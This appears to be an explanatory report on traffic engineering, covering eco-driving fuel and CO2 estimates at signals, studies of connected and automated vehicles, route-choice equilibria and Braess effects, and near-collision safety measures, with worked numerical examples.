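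Signal offsets that suit cars can delay cyclists. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers a 300-metre block in about 22 seconds, while a cyclist at 18 km/h takes 60. If the next light turns green as the first cars arrive, a cyclist who set off with them gets there 38 seconds later. With a 42-second green, only cyclists who set off in the first 3 seconds or so of the previous light's green will get through. The data used to retime signals in Birmingham came from cars alone, so they could not show such delays. Any city that copies the method should measure cycling and walking delays separately.

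Buses have a similar problem, because a 20-second stop makes them miss the green that the cars behind them catch. Control rules that count vehicles, such as max pressure, make this worse because they would favour ten cars carrying 15 people over a bus carrying 40. Weighting each vehicle by the number of people on board would favour the bus, so a city needs estimates of delay per person as well as per vehicle before it chooses a form of control.

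## Estimating fuel and emissions when cars adjust speed for signals

Eco-driving at signals means slowing early to arrive on green. It mainly saves kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared), which braking would turn into heat and the engine would have to supply again.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), 200 metres from a light that will turn green in 20 seconds. If it holds its speed, it reaches the light too early, stops, and then needs 147 kilojoules (kJ) of kinetic energy to get back to 14 metres per second. If it slows to 10 metres per second, it arrives as the light changes and needs only 72 kJ to regain its speed. With an engine that turns a quarter of the fuel's energy into motion, the 75 kJ difference saves about 9 millilitres of petrol, or 22 grams of CO2. Slowing down also saves about 4 seconds, because the car is already moving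 when it crosses the line.

The example ignores the time the car takes to slow down. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it has to slow to 9.5 metres per second to avoid arriving early, and then needs 80 kJ to speed up again. A queue makes a bigger difference. Five waiting cars take about 10 seconds to clear, so the car should arrive after 30 seconds, at an average of 6.7 metres per second. It then saves 33 kJ instead of 75. The example also leaves out slopes, idling, and air and rolling resistance.

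Electric cars save less energy per avoided stop because their motors recover some of the energy when braking. If 60 percent of the braking energy gets back to the wheels, which is an assumption, the stop uses 59 kJ and the slowdown uses 29 kJ, so the saving falls from 75 kJ to 30 kJ. The resulting CO2 emissions depend on the power stations that supply the electricity. The best speed is harder to choose for hybrids because it also depends on when the engine and the motor run. In the simulations of *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026), hybrids used less energy when a planner chose speed, engine power and regenerative braking together than when it planned the motion alone, but the combined plan took longer to compute.

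### Turning a speed record into grams

Emission models for individual cars base their estimates on how hard the engine works. At a steady 10 metres per second on a flat road, the example car needs roughly 2 kilowatts to overcome air and rolling resistance. Accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared from the same speed takes about 24 kilowatts. A few seconds of acceleration can therefore burn as much fuel as a much longer period of cruising.

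Some models calculate this power directly. *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections* (Jayawardana and Wu, 2022) uses one that estimates fuel use as the sum of a constant, a term proportional to power and a term proportional to power squared. During braking, only the constant remains. VT-Micro, from Virginia Tech, instead calculates the rate of fuel use or emissions from speed and acceleration. It uses a polynomial fitted to measurements of vehicles driven on rollers in a laboratory, according to *Integrated Simulation Platform for Quantifying the Traffic-Induced Environmental and Health Impacts* (2023).

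MOVES sorts driving time into operating modes defined by speed, acceleration and power per tonne. It multiplies the time in each mode by a standard emission rate and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for the example car, from 200 metres before the light to 125 metres after it. The modes are simplified and the rates are invented but realistic for a petrol car.

| Operating mode | CO2 (grams per second) | Car that stops (seconds) | Car that slows (seconds) |
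|---|---|---|---|
| Braking or idling | 0.7 | 9 | 0 |
| Cruising at 10 m/s | 1.2 | 0 | 20 |
| Cruising at 14 m/s | 1.6 | 15 | 7 |
| Accelerating from 0 to 10 m/s | 3.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Accelerating from 10 to 14 m/s | 8.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 34 s, 80 g | 30 s, 61 g |

Slowing early cuts CO2 by 24 percent over these 325 metres. A model based on average speed would miss most of that reduction. On the approach to the light, both cars cover 200 metres in 20 seconds, so the model would estimate identical emissions for them. Over the whole distance they average 34 and 39 km/h, and a typical average-speed curve shows only a few percent difference in emissions per kilometre between those speeds. Many city emission inventories use such curves, which are adequate for totalling a year's traffic emissions but unsuitable for judging eco-driving.

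MOVES is too slow for this work. It takes about three minutes per scenario, and its designers built it for regional air quality plans. In *NeuralMOVES*, Ramirez-Sanchez, Tang and colleagues (2025) inferred its second-by-second emission rates from its outputs. They ran it on a car holding a constant speed for five seconds, ran it again with one second of acceleration added, and took the difference as the emissions for that second. Repeating this for 109 million combinations of speed, acceleration, slope, weather and vehicle took four workstations several weeks. They then trained a small neural network to reproduce the results, with an average error of 6 percent.

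That error is relative to MOVES, which is itself a model. Tests against real cars are rarer. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple speed-and-acceleration model with the measured fuel use of a Toyota RAV4 on laboratory rollers. The model's total was within 0.6 percent of the measured value on a motorway test cycle and 2.5 percent on a mixed one, but 14 percent too low on an aggressive one. Errors of this kind make the fuel savings from smoother driving look smaller than they are. If a model underestimated fuel use in jerky driving by 14 percent and got smooth driving right, a true saving of 20 percent would appear as 7 percent.

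The choice of model can change a study's main result. Jayawardana and Wu report that eco-driving by every car at a simulated intersection cut fuel use by 18 percent and CO2 by 25 percent. The two cuts should be equal for a petrol car, but they differ because the fuel figure comes from the power-based model and the CO2 figure comes from the simulator's default emission model, which uses a European handbook. The fuel model also uses a mass of 3,152 kg, about twice that of an ordinary car.

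### Why the cars behind save fuel too

On a single-lane street, drivers behind a car that slows early have to slow as well. They often reach the light after it has turned green and avoid a stop, even without knowing the signal's timing. The benefit can therefore be proportionally larger than the share of controlled cars.

Suppose five cars in one lane would all have stopped at a red light, and each has a 10 percent chance of being controlled. A car avoids the stop if it or any car ahead of it in the group is controlled. On average, 26 percent of the cars avoid stopping, or 41 percent in groups of ten. With half of all cars controlled, the average for groups of five rises to 81 percent, so each additional controlled car prevents fewer stops.

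The count assumes that nobody overtakes. On a street with two lanes in each direction, drivers pull out to pass the slow car and may fill the gap in front of it, which forces it to brake. Yang and colleagues found in 2016 that, because of this lane changing, eco-driving could increase fuel use when few cars were controlled.

### The MIT study of three cities

Most eco-driving studies cover one or a few intersections, and their results vary enormously. A 2020 review by Mintsis and colleagues found savings of 2 to 56 percent. The average over 21 studies was 17 percent, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, a study led from MIT that appeared in a journal in 2025, tried to replace this scatter with an estimate for whole cities. They simulated about 6,000 intersections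 with signals in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. (The paper gives the total as both 6,011 and 6,110.)

The lanes and speed limits came from OpenStreetMap, the slopes from geological surveys and the traffic volumes from official daily counts. The simulated human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, fitted to drone recordings from Florida. Neural-network approximations of the MOVES emissions model calculated the CO2. Combining the intersections with four shares of controlled cars, four seasons, and peak and off-peak traffic gave about 200,000 scenarios. Variations in weather and vehicle type brought the total to a million. Temperature and humidity had almost no effect on the percentage saved, so the scenarios were less varied than one might expect from a million.

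The team trained the controllers by reinforcement learning. Each controlled car receives its own speed, its distance from the light, the signal timing, and the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the controller sets its acceleration. At every time step the car earns a reward:

reward = v − α × (1 if the car has stopped, otherwise 0) − β × e

Here v is the car's speed, e is its CO2 emissions, and a car counts as stopped below 1 metre per second. (The paper prints plus signs before both weights, but describes the terms as penalties.) The speed term discourages the controller from saving fuel by crawling. With β set to 3, the team trained one version with α = 35, which puts avoiding stops ahead of almost everything else, and another with α = 10, which drives more like a person. They did this separately for 28 groups of intersections and shares, giving 14 controllers for each share of controlled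 cars.

Simulating each intersection separately could hide damage elsewhere, so a controller had to meet three constraints:

- The intersection had to pass at least as many vehicles as with ordinary driving.
- The next intersection had to have room for any extra vehicles. The test was whether queues there would fill less than 30 percent of the lane on average.
- Average waiting time at the previous intersection could not rise, as it would if slow cars blocked the exit.

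For each scenario, the team chose the controller with the lowest emissions among those that met all three requirements. If none did, the cars drove normally and the saving was zero.

When every car was controlled, CO2 emissions at intersections fell by 11 to 22 percent. The table lists the savings by city, with ranges covering peak and off-peak hours.

| City | 10% of cars | 20% | 50% | 100% | Saving at 10% as a share of full saving |
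|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4.6–5.6% | 6.6–7.9% | 12.8–14.5% | 21% | 22–26% |
| Los Angeles | 3.7–4.6% | 5.1–6.1% | 9.1–10.4% | 15% | 24–31% |
| San Francisco | 6.4% | 7.2% | 8.9–9.6% | 11% | 57–59% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 25 to 50 percent for the last column, which is narrower than the range in its detailed results. San Francisco's figure is high partly because its total is low. Its short blocks leave little room to adjust speed, so additional controlled cars add little. The 10 percent column is the useful one for a city planning for the next decade, and the three cities are much closer together in that column, at roughly 4 to 6 percent.

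### Which intersections to equip first

About 70 percent of the benefit came from 20 percent of the intersections, so a city that can afford only a few roadside transmitters might still get much of the benefit. But the best fifth of intersections at a 10 percent share overlapped little with the best fifth at higher shares, so the first transmitters may be poorly placed as the share grows.

Some of this reshuffling may not be real. When one car in ten is controlled, the saving at a single intersection is small and depends on where those few cars happen to be, and the team ran each scenario only five times. An intersection's saving can also drop from large to zero if it narrowly fails a constraint. At a 10 percent share, none of the nine factors they examined, including traffic volume, speed limit and block length, correlated with the saving more strongly than 0.1 in any city, so the ranking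 at that share is a weak basis for an investment plan.

The pattern is clearer at full adoption, where the saving rises with the length of the approach (correlations of 0.28 to 0.47) and with the speed limit (0.16 to 0.30). Long approaches with high speed limits are therefore the surest places to start. A city can also avoid having to choose between intersections by sending signal timings over the mobile network, which the study allows for and which needs no transmitter at each corner.

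Jayawardana and colleagues also found that the effect of longer green times reverses as the share of controlled cars grows. At a 10 percent share, approaches with green for more of the cycle had smaller savings, perhaps because fewer cars there faced a red light. At 100 percent, their savings were slightly larger, perhaps because a longer green gives controlled cars more chances to arrive in time. The researchers conclude that cities will have to update their signal timing guidelines as eco-driving spreads.

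The evidence for this is too thin to justify retiming signals in any city. The correlation goes from −0.06 in all three cities to between 0.01 and 0.04. Even a correlation of −0.06 explains less than half a percent of the variation between approaches, and it is statistically significant only because the sample is so large. It also comes from comparing different approaches, so it doesn't show what would happen if a city lengthened the green at one of them.

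### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

Jayawardana and colleagues describe their savings as a lower bound. Their controllers are imperfect, the study counts the saving as zero wherever a constraint fails, and the simulated signals run the best fixed plan the team could find, which real signals seldom do. These are good reasons to think that better control could save more in the simulated cities, but they don't show that a real city would save at least this much.

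Reverting to ordinary driving removes the bad results and some of the good ones. Suppose eco-driving changes emissions at four equally busy intersections by −20, −10, +5 and +15 percent, an average cut of 2.5 percent. If the analyst switches it off at the two intersections where it raises emissions, the average cut becomes 7.5 percent. A city could do the same, but it would need an accurate simulation of every intersection, repeated as the share of connected and automated vehicles grows. Choosing the best of 14 controllers also favours those that did well by chance, unless the analyst tests the chosen controller again on new runs.

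Fixed-time signals are the most generous assumption because they let the simulated cars know exactly when the light will change, from up to 750 metres away and for several cycles ahead. Actuated signals vary their greens with traffic, so cars cannot know their timing that exactly. A 2014 study by Mahler and Vahidi, cited by Jayawardana and colleagues, found a 16 percent gain in fuel economy over 1,000 simulations with several signals, but only 6 percent with actuated ones.

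In the opening example, if the car learns 4 seconds before it reaches the line that the green will be 4 seconds late, it has 40 metres left and 8 seconds to cover them. It must slow to 5 metres per second, which removes three-quarters of the saving. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Resilience Evaluation of Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, tested controllers on a real automated car, delaying the green by up to 6 seconds as the car approached. Controllers that kept recalculating the best speed profile performed more consistently than those using a ready-made formula, although the formula did about as well when nothing went wrong.

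The simulation also leaves out events that would sometimes force a controlled car to brake and depart from its planned speed. Pedestrians never cross against the light, cyclists stay in separate lanes, and no driver has to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic to turn. The team had to estimate traffic volumes in California, where many streets have no counts. With so many favourable assumptions, 11 to 22 percent is better treated as an optimistic estimate for full adoption than as a minimum.

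Jayawardana and Wu's earlier study gave an even more optimistic estimate for partial adoption. In simulations of one four-way intersection where all traffic went straight, they found at least half the benefit of full adoption when 25 percent of cars adjusted their speed for signals. Interpolating between the three-city results for the same share gives nearly 70 percent of the full benefit in San Francisco but only about 36 to 45 percent in Atlanta and Los Angeles, so the earlier estimate is too high for those two cities.

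### Tests with real cars

Ard, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control*, measured the fuel use of a real Mazda on a test track in South Carolina. The signals and other traffic were simulated, and the simulation sent their positions to the car as it drove. The team made 62 runs, each covering up to 1.5 km of single-lane road with four intersections. One of the two routes copied the signals on Peachtree Street in Atlanta.

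The baseline was the same car driven by a computer model of a human driver. Automation without signal data improved fuel economy by 13 to 15 percent by avoiding needless braking and acceleration. With signal data, the improvement was 19 to 36 percent. Journey times stayed within 3 percent of the baseline. Part of the 19 to 36 percent improvement therefore comes from smooth automated driving, which doesn't require communication with signals.

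Compared with automation alone, signal data improved fuel efficiency by 13 to 26 percent when cars received it at least 300 metres away, but by as little as 4 percent at 150 metres. Other drivers also gained more at longer ranges. When two of the virtual cars ahead were connected, the Mazda in its human-driver mode was 14 to 22 percent more fuel-efficient at those ranges, but only 2 to 7 percent more at 150 metres, where some of the simulated followers did up to 10 percent worse. These results support the claim that followers benefit, but they come from a road where nobody could overtake.

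Argonne National Laboratory's *V2I Energy Savings on Track* (2023), a summary of the same tests, gives the largest saving as 25 percent instead of 36. The gap may come from a difference in units, because the paper uses "fuel savings" and "fuel economy" interchangeably, and a car that goes 36 percent farther on each litre uses 26 percent less fuel. Anyone combining results from several studies should first convert them to fuel per kilometre.

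Another frequently cited test took place at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. In *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles*, Mahbub, Karri and colleagues (2020) report 20 percent better fuel economy and 17 percent less travel time for a plug-in hybrid Audi. The travel time saving was smaller than the 26 percent the team had found in simulation. The route had a motorway ramp, a slow zone and a roundabout but no traffic signals, and every other vehicle was virtual and connected. The test is evidence that coordinated cars can avoid stopping where roads meet, but it offers little evidence about traffic lights or mixed traffic.

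The Mazda and Audi tests both used a computer model for some or all of their human-driving baseline. In the Mazda tests, the modeled driver was the most aggressive and reached the highest speeds, which makes any alternative look better. *InterSim* (2026) compared 70 trips by people in a driving simulator with 70 by an eco-driving program, but with no other traffic on the road. Liang and colleagues note that most field tests have also used flat roads, fixed signal timings and little or no traffic. Nobody has yet measured how eco-driving affects all the vehicles at a busy intersection with a realistic mix of drivers.

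### From intersections to a city total

The MIT percentages apply to CO2 emitted near intersections, so a city has to estimate what share of its total emissions that represents. For their national calculation, Jayawardana and colleagues use 52 percent of all vehicle miles, which is every mile driven on American arterial and collector roads, including rural ones where the nearest signal may be many kilometres away. Their comparison of the savings with the national emissions of Israel and Nigeria depends on that figure.

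MIT's *Eco-driving measures could significantly reduce vehicle emissions* (2025) states that idling at signals could cause as much as 15 percent of CO2 from American land transport. That figure is 52 percent multiplied by 28 percent, where 28 percent is the average saving in 21 earlier studies plus one standard deviation. The result is a high estimate of what eco-driving might save and is not based on measurements of idling.

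For a more cautious estimate, suppose that 40 percent of a hypothetical city's traffic CO2 comes from driving near signals, and that 10 percent of cars receive signal timings and act on them, either automatically or through advice to the driver. The three-city results suggest a saving of 3.7 to 6.4 percent near signals, or 1.5 to 2.6 percent of all the city's traffic CO2. If two-thirds of the signals are actuated, and the saving there is three-eighths as large, as in Mahler and Vahidi's simulations, the citywide saving falls to between 0.9 and 1.5 percent. Savings from smoothing stop-and-go waves on motorways need a separate estimate.

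Retimed signals and eco-driving remove some of the same stops, so adding their separate savings, a common mistake, overstates the total. If retiming removes a fifth of the stops on a street, eco-driving can reduce only the remaining four-fifths. Savings from eco-driving and electrification also overlap, because each avoided stop saves less CO2 as hybrid and electric cars become more common. For San Francisco, Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that an average 20 percent adoption of eco-driving between 2024 and 2050 would cut emissions by about 7 percent on its own, and by about 17 percent together with the expected growth in hybrid and electric cars. Cathy Wu, the study's senior author, warns that smoother intersections could attract more traffic and cancel some of the savings.

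## Predicting route choice and congestion across the network

Gains on single lanes and at single intersections cannot simply be added up to get the gain for the city. Suppose 700 vehicles an hour arrive at a street with two signals, one block apart (the figures are invented). The first signal can pass 600 vehicles an hour and the second 650. Automation raises the first signal's limit by 20 percent, to 720, but does nothing for the second, where buses and turning cars limit the flow. The street now passes 650 vehicles an hour, only 8 percent more than before, because the second signal is now the bottleneck.

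The queue at the second signal grows by 50 cars an hour. A 300-metre block holds about 43 human-driven cars, so it fills in 52 minutes. The queue then spills back into the first intersection and blocks a cross street that had no queue before. Drivers also switch to whichever streets become faster, which moves queues from one street to another.

### Equilibrium, optimum and the volume-delay formula

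Planners usually assume that drivers settle into a user equilibrium, also called a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing route. All the routes in use between the same two places therefore take equally long. The system optimum is the pattern of routes with the smallest total travel time. It seldom arises by itself because it usually requires some drivers to take a route that is not their fastest.

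To find either pattern, an analyst needs to know how long each road takes at each level of traffic. The standard volume-delay formula comes from a 1964 manual of the US Bureau of Public Roads:

t = t0 × [1 + 0.15 × (v/c)⁴]

Here t0 is the travel time on the empty road, v is the volume of traffic and c is the capacity. A road that takes 10 minutes when empty takes 11.5 minutes when volume equals capacity. A program assigns every trip to a route, calculates the travel times, moves some drivers to faster routes and repeats this until no driver can save time by switching. Automation changes c. If it raises the capacity of the full road by 20 percent, the travel time at the same volume falls from 11.5 to 10.7 minutes.

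The formula is weakest in heavy congestion because it lets a road carry more than its capacity. If cars arrive for an hour at 20 percent above capacity, the last one waits 12 minutes, but the formula adds only about 3 minutes to a 10-minute trip. It also ignores the space that queued cars take up, so queues in the model never block other roads.

### How a faster road can slow everyone down

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can lengthen every trip. Automation can have the same effect by adding capacity in the wrong place.

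In this invented example, 4,000 drivers travel from one side of a city to the other. The northern route starts with a narrow link that takes flow/100 minutes and continues on a wide link that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two links in the opposite order. A connector, which takes flow/k minutes, leads from the end of the northern narrow link to the start of the southern one, so drivers who use it avoid both wide links.

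If x drivers use the connector, each narrow link carries 2,000 + x/2. Drivers stop switching to the connector when it no longer saves time, which happens when the connector and the second narrow link together take 45 minutes:

x/k + (2,000 + x/2)/100 = 45

With k = 100, x is 1,667 and every trip takes 73.3 minutes. If automation doubles the connector's capacity, so that k = 200, x rises to 2,500 and every trip takes 77.5 minutes.

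| Network | Drivers on the connector | Everyone's trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Connector closed | 0 | 65.0 |
| k = 100 | 1,667 | 73.3 |
| k = 200 | 2,500 | 77.5 |
| k = 800 | 4,000 | 85.0 |
| k = 200, and the narrow links' capacity also doubles | 4,000 | 60.0 |

The better connector attracts 833 more drivers to the narrow links, whose capacity has not changed. This happens only when capacity rises more on some links than on others. If capacity doubles on every link that can become congested, 4,000 cars cause the same delay that 2,000 caused before, and the trip takes 60 minutes. Uneven gains are plausible because many older cruise control systems work on a motorway but not in slow city traffic.

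Mehr and Horowitz (2019) formalize this argument as a theorem in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State of Traffic Networks?* They assume that the number of trips is fixed, that automated and human-driven cars both choose their fastest route, and that the volume-delay formula holds on every link. They also assume that an automated car keeps its short headway behind any vehicle, the same assumption that overstated lane capacity at low shares of automated cars.

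Total delay provably never rises as the automated share grows if everyone travels from the same origin to the same destination and automation multiplies capacity by the same factor on every link. For example, if automated cars need half the road space, two of them count as one human-driven car on every link. Replacing human drivers is then equivalent to removing traffic, which never lengthens the trip when there is a single origin and destination.

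When the factor differs between links, the guarantee no longer holds. In the paper's Braess network, only the connector gains capacity, and total delay rises from 504.3 to 518.6 when 10 percent of cars are automated. Those totals match a fifty-fold gain in the connector's capacity, but the paper states a doubling, which would give totals of about 545 and 547, a rise of 0.4 percent. In another example, every link gains at least 10 percent in capacity, yet delay is higher at full automation than with none. This result also depends on the fifty-fold gain, and with a doubling, delay would fall slightly. The examples show that automation can increase delay in theory, but not that the increase would be large.

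The guarantee also fails when people travel between different places and automation is more common on some trips than on others. In another example from Mehr and Horowitz, 17 units of traffic go from A to B, 90 from B to C, and 20 from A to C, either directly or through B. Automating only the A–B trips cuts their travel time from 18 to 9.5. Because that road is now faster, more A–C drivers go through B, which adds traffic to the road from B to C and raises the travel time there from 91 to 95.25. Total delay rises by 1.4 percent. Mehr and Horowitz suggest that this could happen if a rich neighbourhood adopted automated cars first.

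The increase in delay also has a proven limit. If automation multiplies capacity by the same factor on every road, total delay can't exceed 4/3 of its level without automation when travel times rise in proportion to flow. If travel times rise with the fourth power of flow, as is usually assumed, the limit is about 2.15 times that level. Both figures are upper bounds, not predictions of the actual delay.

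Mixed traffic can have several equilibria. In one example, two identical routes share 2 units of traffic, half of it automated, and the equilibrium flow on one route can be anything from 0.75 to 1.25. On networks with uneven gains, total delay can also differ between equilibria. An analyst should therefore start the calculation from several different assignments and report the range of results.

### How much better routing could save

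The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. In the Braess example with k = 200, the optimum sends only 250 drivers over the connector and gives an average trip of 64.8 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 77.5/64.8, or 1.20. The price of anarchy cannot exceed 4/3 when there is one type of vehicle and travel times rise linearly with flow.

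Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, show that in mixed traffic there is no limit to the ratio between total travel time when everyone picks their own fastest route and the lowest possible total. In a version of their example, 100 human drivers and 1,000 automated cars can use either of two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes an hour if all 100 human drivers use it, less if fewer do, and no time if none do, while automated cars add no delay there. If everyone uses the second road, each trip takes an hour and nobody can save time by switching, so the total is 1,100 vehicle-hours. If the human drivers take the first road instead, their trips still take an hour, but the automated cars' trips take no time and the total falls to 100 vehicle-hours. The ratio is 11, and it can be made arbitrarily large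 by changing the numbers.

Real automated cars take up road space, so a limit applies again. For linear travel times, the limit proved in the 2017 paper is 4/(4 − r) when r is below 4, where r is the largest ratio, on any road, between the space needed by one type of car and by the other. If human-driven cars need twice as much space as automated ones, r is 2 and selfish routing can at most double the total.

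Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, extend the proof to the full volume-delay formula. They cover both automated cars that follow every vehicle closely and those that follow only each other closely. With the fourth power and r = 2, their limit is about 34, which is far too loose for planning. The proof assumes that cars arrive in random order and that traffic on one road never delays traffic on another, so it leaves out spillback.

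Their examples are more useful than the limits because they show that travel time depends on which cars use which road. Automated cars may follow closely on motorways but leave long gaps on streets with pedestrians. Suppose a human-driven stream and an automated stream share two roads. Each stream needs twice as much space on one road as on the other, and the better road is different for each. Traffic can settle with both streams on the roads where they need more space, because no driver gains by switching alone. If the streams swapped roads, every trip would take half as long, assuming linear travel times.

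### What a centrally routed fleet can do

A fleet operator can coordinate the routes of many cars. In the Braess example with k = 200, suppose the operator keeps all its cars off the connector and everyone else takes the fastest route.

| Fleet's share of traffic | Fleet's trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 37.5% | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 50% | 75.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
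| 75% | 70.0 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| 94% | 66.3 | 43.8 | 64.8 |

A small fleet does not reduce average travel time, because other drivers take every place it gives up on the connector. The average starts to fall only when the fleet exceeds 37.5 percent of traffic, and it reaches the optimum at about 94 percent. These thresholds apply only to this network. Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras (2019) tested a fleet that minimises its own total cost among selfish drivers and found that both groups gained even at small shares. A city therefore has to calculate the threshold for its own streets.

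Fleet passengers have longer trips than other travelers, but they are better off than they would be without coordination. Their incentive to abandon the coordinated routes also grows as coordination succeeds. A fleet car that switched to the connector would save 5 minutes when the fleet makes up half the traffic, and 15 minutes when it makes up three-quarters.

Whether an operator keeps its cars off the connector depends on its size. Each car that switches to the connector saves 5 minutes but adds 0.01 minutes to the trip of every car on one of the two outer routes. If a single company runs half the traffic, 1,000 of its cars are on that route and together lose 10 minutes, so it should keep its cars off the connector even if it cares only about its own passengers. If ten equal companies share that half, each has 100 cars on the route and loses only 1 minute, so each gains by switching. Companies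 that compete for passengers have even more reason to use the connector, since passengers can easily see a rival's faster trips in an app.

A city could pay operators to accept slower routes, for instance through lower tolls. It would also have to decide which neighbourhoods should have the remaining queues. Ngoduy, Hoang and Vu (2021), in *Multiclass dynamic system optimum solution for mixed traffic*, start from the possibility that several solutions have the same minimum total travel time but put queues in different places. None of this strictly needs automation, because a navigation app could coordinate human drivers in the same way if they followed its advice.

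*Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models four profit-seeking ride-hailing companies with automated and human-driven cars. They compete on the Sioux Falls network, a common test case with 24 nodes and 76 links, where travellers choose between hailing a car and driving themselves. Average travel time was lowest when the companies could automate about half of their cars, but it varied little with the share. Because this share applies only to ride-hailing fleets, the result does not mean that a city does best when half of all its cars are automated.

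The companies could also make automated rides longer than the fastest route by a set factor. As this factor rose, their profits rose, and travellers switched to human-driven taxis and their own cars. Total distance and driving time generally fell, which Hou and colleagues attribute to a more efficient network. Another possible reason is that people who drive themselves don't need an empty car to come and pick them up.

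In the model's equations, the factor only multiplies ride time, and the cars still take the fastest routes. Because fares include a charge for time, a slower ride brings in more money. The study is therefore better evidence that time-based fares reward slow trips than that coordinated routing relieves congestion.

### Measuring the capacity of a whole network

A district has a flow-density curve like that of a single lane, but it shows trips completed per hour instead of vehicles passing a point. For example, a hypothetical district with 5,000 cars averaging 18 km/h on 3 km trips completes 30,000 trips an hour. With 10,000 cars averaging 6 km/h, it completes only 20,000. The peak of the curve is the network's capacity. A curve produced by microsimulation already includes the effects of spillback and signals, which the sum of the lane capacities leaves out. The curve is most reliable when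 congestion is spread evenly across the district.

Tympakianaki, Nogues and colleagues simulated traffic in parts of Barcelona, Bilbao and Athens as the share of automated cars grew, in *Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Networks* (2021). The automated cars had no connection to other vehicles but drove aggressively, keeping shorter gaps than human drivers and reacting in 0.4 seconds rather than 0.8. In Barcelona, capacity rose steadily to 21 percent above its starting value at full automation. In Bilbao, the gain peaked at 17 percent when about 60 percent of cars were automated and then levelled off, perhaps because queues spilled back or the signals were not coordinated. Cutting the reaction time further, to 0.1 seconds, made no significant difference, which suggests that following distances were no longer the main limit.

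The Athens model is the most realistic, with measured traffic, lorries, buses and bus lanes, and it shows the smallest gain. Its fitted curve implies that capacity rises by about 6 percent at full automation and falls slightly when the automated share is below about 37 percent. The loss is doubtful, because the curve also shows one at zero percent, where capacity cannot have changed. The other two models contain only cars, and their traffic volumes were invented to fill the network. The Barcelona curve predicted the Bilbao results well, but the Athens curve differed significantly from both. A curve from a cars-only model is therefore unsuitable for a city with many buses and lorries.

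Tympakianaki and colleagues then converted capacity into travel time. They counted each vehicle as a fraction of an ordinary car (0.83 in Barcelona at full automation) and put the reduced volume into the volume-delay formula. This cuts travel time by 7 percent on a road where volume equals capacity, and by 16 percent where volume exceeds capacity by 30 percent. The same gain in capacity can therefore save a larger share of travel time in a city that was more congested to begin with.

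The conversion applies the same gain to every road and every trip, so it can only predict a fall in total travel time. To find out whether a Braess effect could occur, an analyst needs separate factors for motorways, main roads and side streets.

*Simulation and Queueing Network Model Formulation of Mixed Automated and Non-automated Traffic* (Bailey, 2016) models Lausanne as a network of 902 queues on 603 roads. A queue that fills its road blocks the queues behind it, so the model includes the spillback that the volume-delay formula leaves out. But the model takes the proportion of cars turning at each intersection as given, so drivers do not reroute in response to queues.

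In Bailey's queueing model, saturation flow rises from 2,100 vehicles per hour with human drivers to 2,800 with automated cars, which react to a green light in 0.1 seconds instead of 1.6. Bailey assigned automated cars to the trips where they would save the most time, up to 44 percent of all trips. Average travel time fell almost steadily as their share grew. The model's travel times were 1.5 to 2 minutes too short compared with a microsimulation of the same city, and it also understated the percentage saved. It runs quickly enough to compare many signal plans, but it estimates the size of the benefit poorly.

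Bailey's simulation of a single signal shows that a modest gain in capacity can cut travel time substantially. With 15 seconds of green per minute, the signal could pass about 525 human-driven or 700 automated cars an hour, and demand was 600 cars an hour. Average travel time fell from 4.68 minutes with no automated cars to 2.24 minutes with 20 percent and 0.94 minutes with 100 percent. Savings this large occur only where demand lies between the old capacity and the new one.

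At higher demand, automation seemed to lengthen trips because it let more cars onto the full road and the simulator did not count the time cars spent waiting to enter. Comparisons of travel times should include that wait.

The largest reduction in this group, up to 49 percent of total travel time, comes from a 2019 assignment model of a small test network. The model assigns every car, including those with human drivers, to the route that minimises total travel time across the network, so drivers don't crowd onto an improved road at the expense of others. It also assumes that human drivers react in 2 seconds and automated cars in as little as 0.1, so automation greatly increases lane capacity. The 49 percent is a best case for a city where everyone accepts an assigned route. A forecast for drivers who choose their own routes needs a user equilibrium model instead.

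## Measuring near-collision risk

Simulations produce travel times directly but are a poor source of crash counts, because modellers program simulated cars to avoid collisions. Crash records do not cover future traffic, and even a busy intersection may have only a few injury crashes a year. Analysts therefore count near-collisions, usually called conflicts. They identify conflicts using surrogate safety measures, which are calculated from the positions and speeds of pairs of vehicles.

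### Three measures of a near-collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. When one car follows another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second is 12 metres behind one travelling at 8. The gap closes by 6 metres every second, so the TTC is 12/6, or 2.0 seconds.

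Required deceleration is the steady braking that would just prevent a collision if the car ahead held its speed. It equals the speed difference squared, divided by twice the gap. With a speed difference of 6 metres per second and a gap of 12 metres, it is 36/24, or 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. This holds only if the following driver brakes at once. If the driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 6 metres, the time to collision falls to 1.0 second and the required deceleration doubles to 3.0 metres per second squared.

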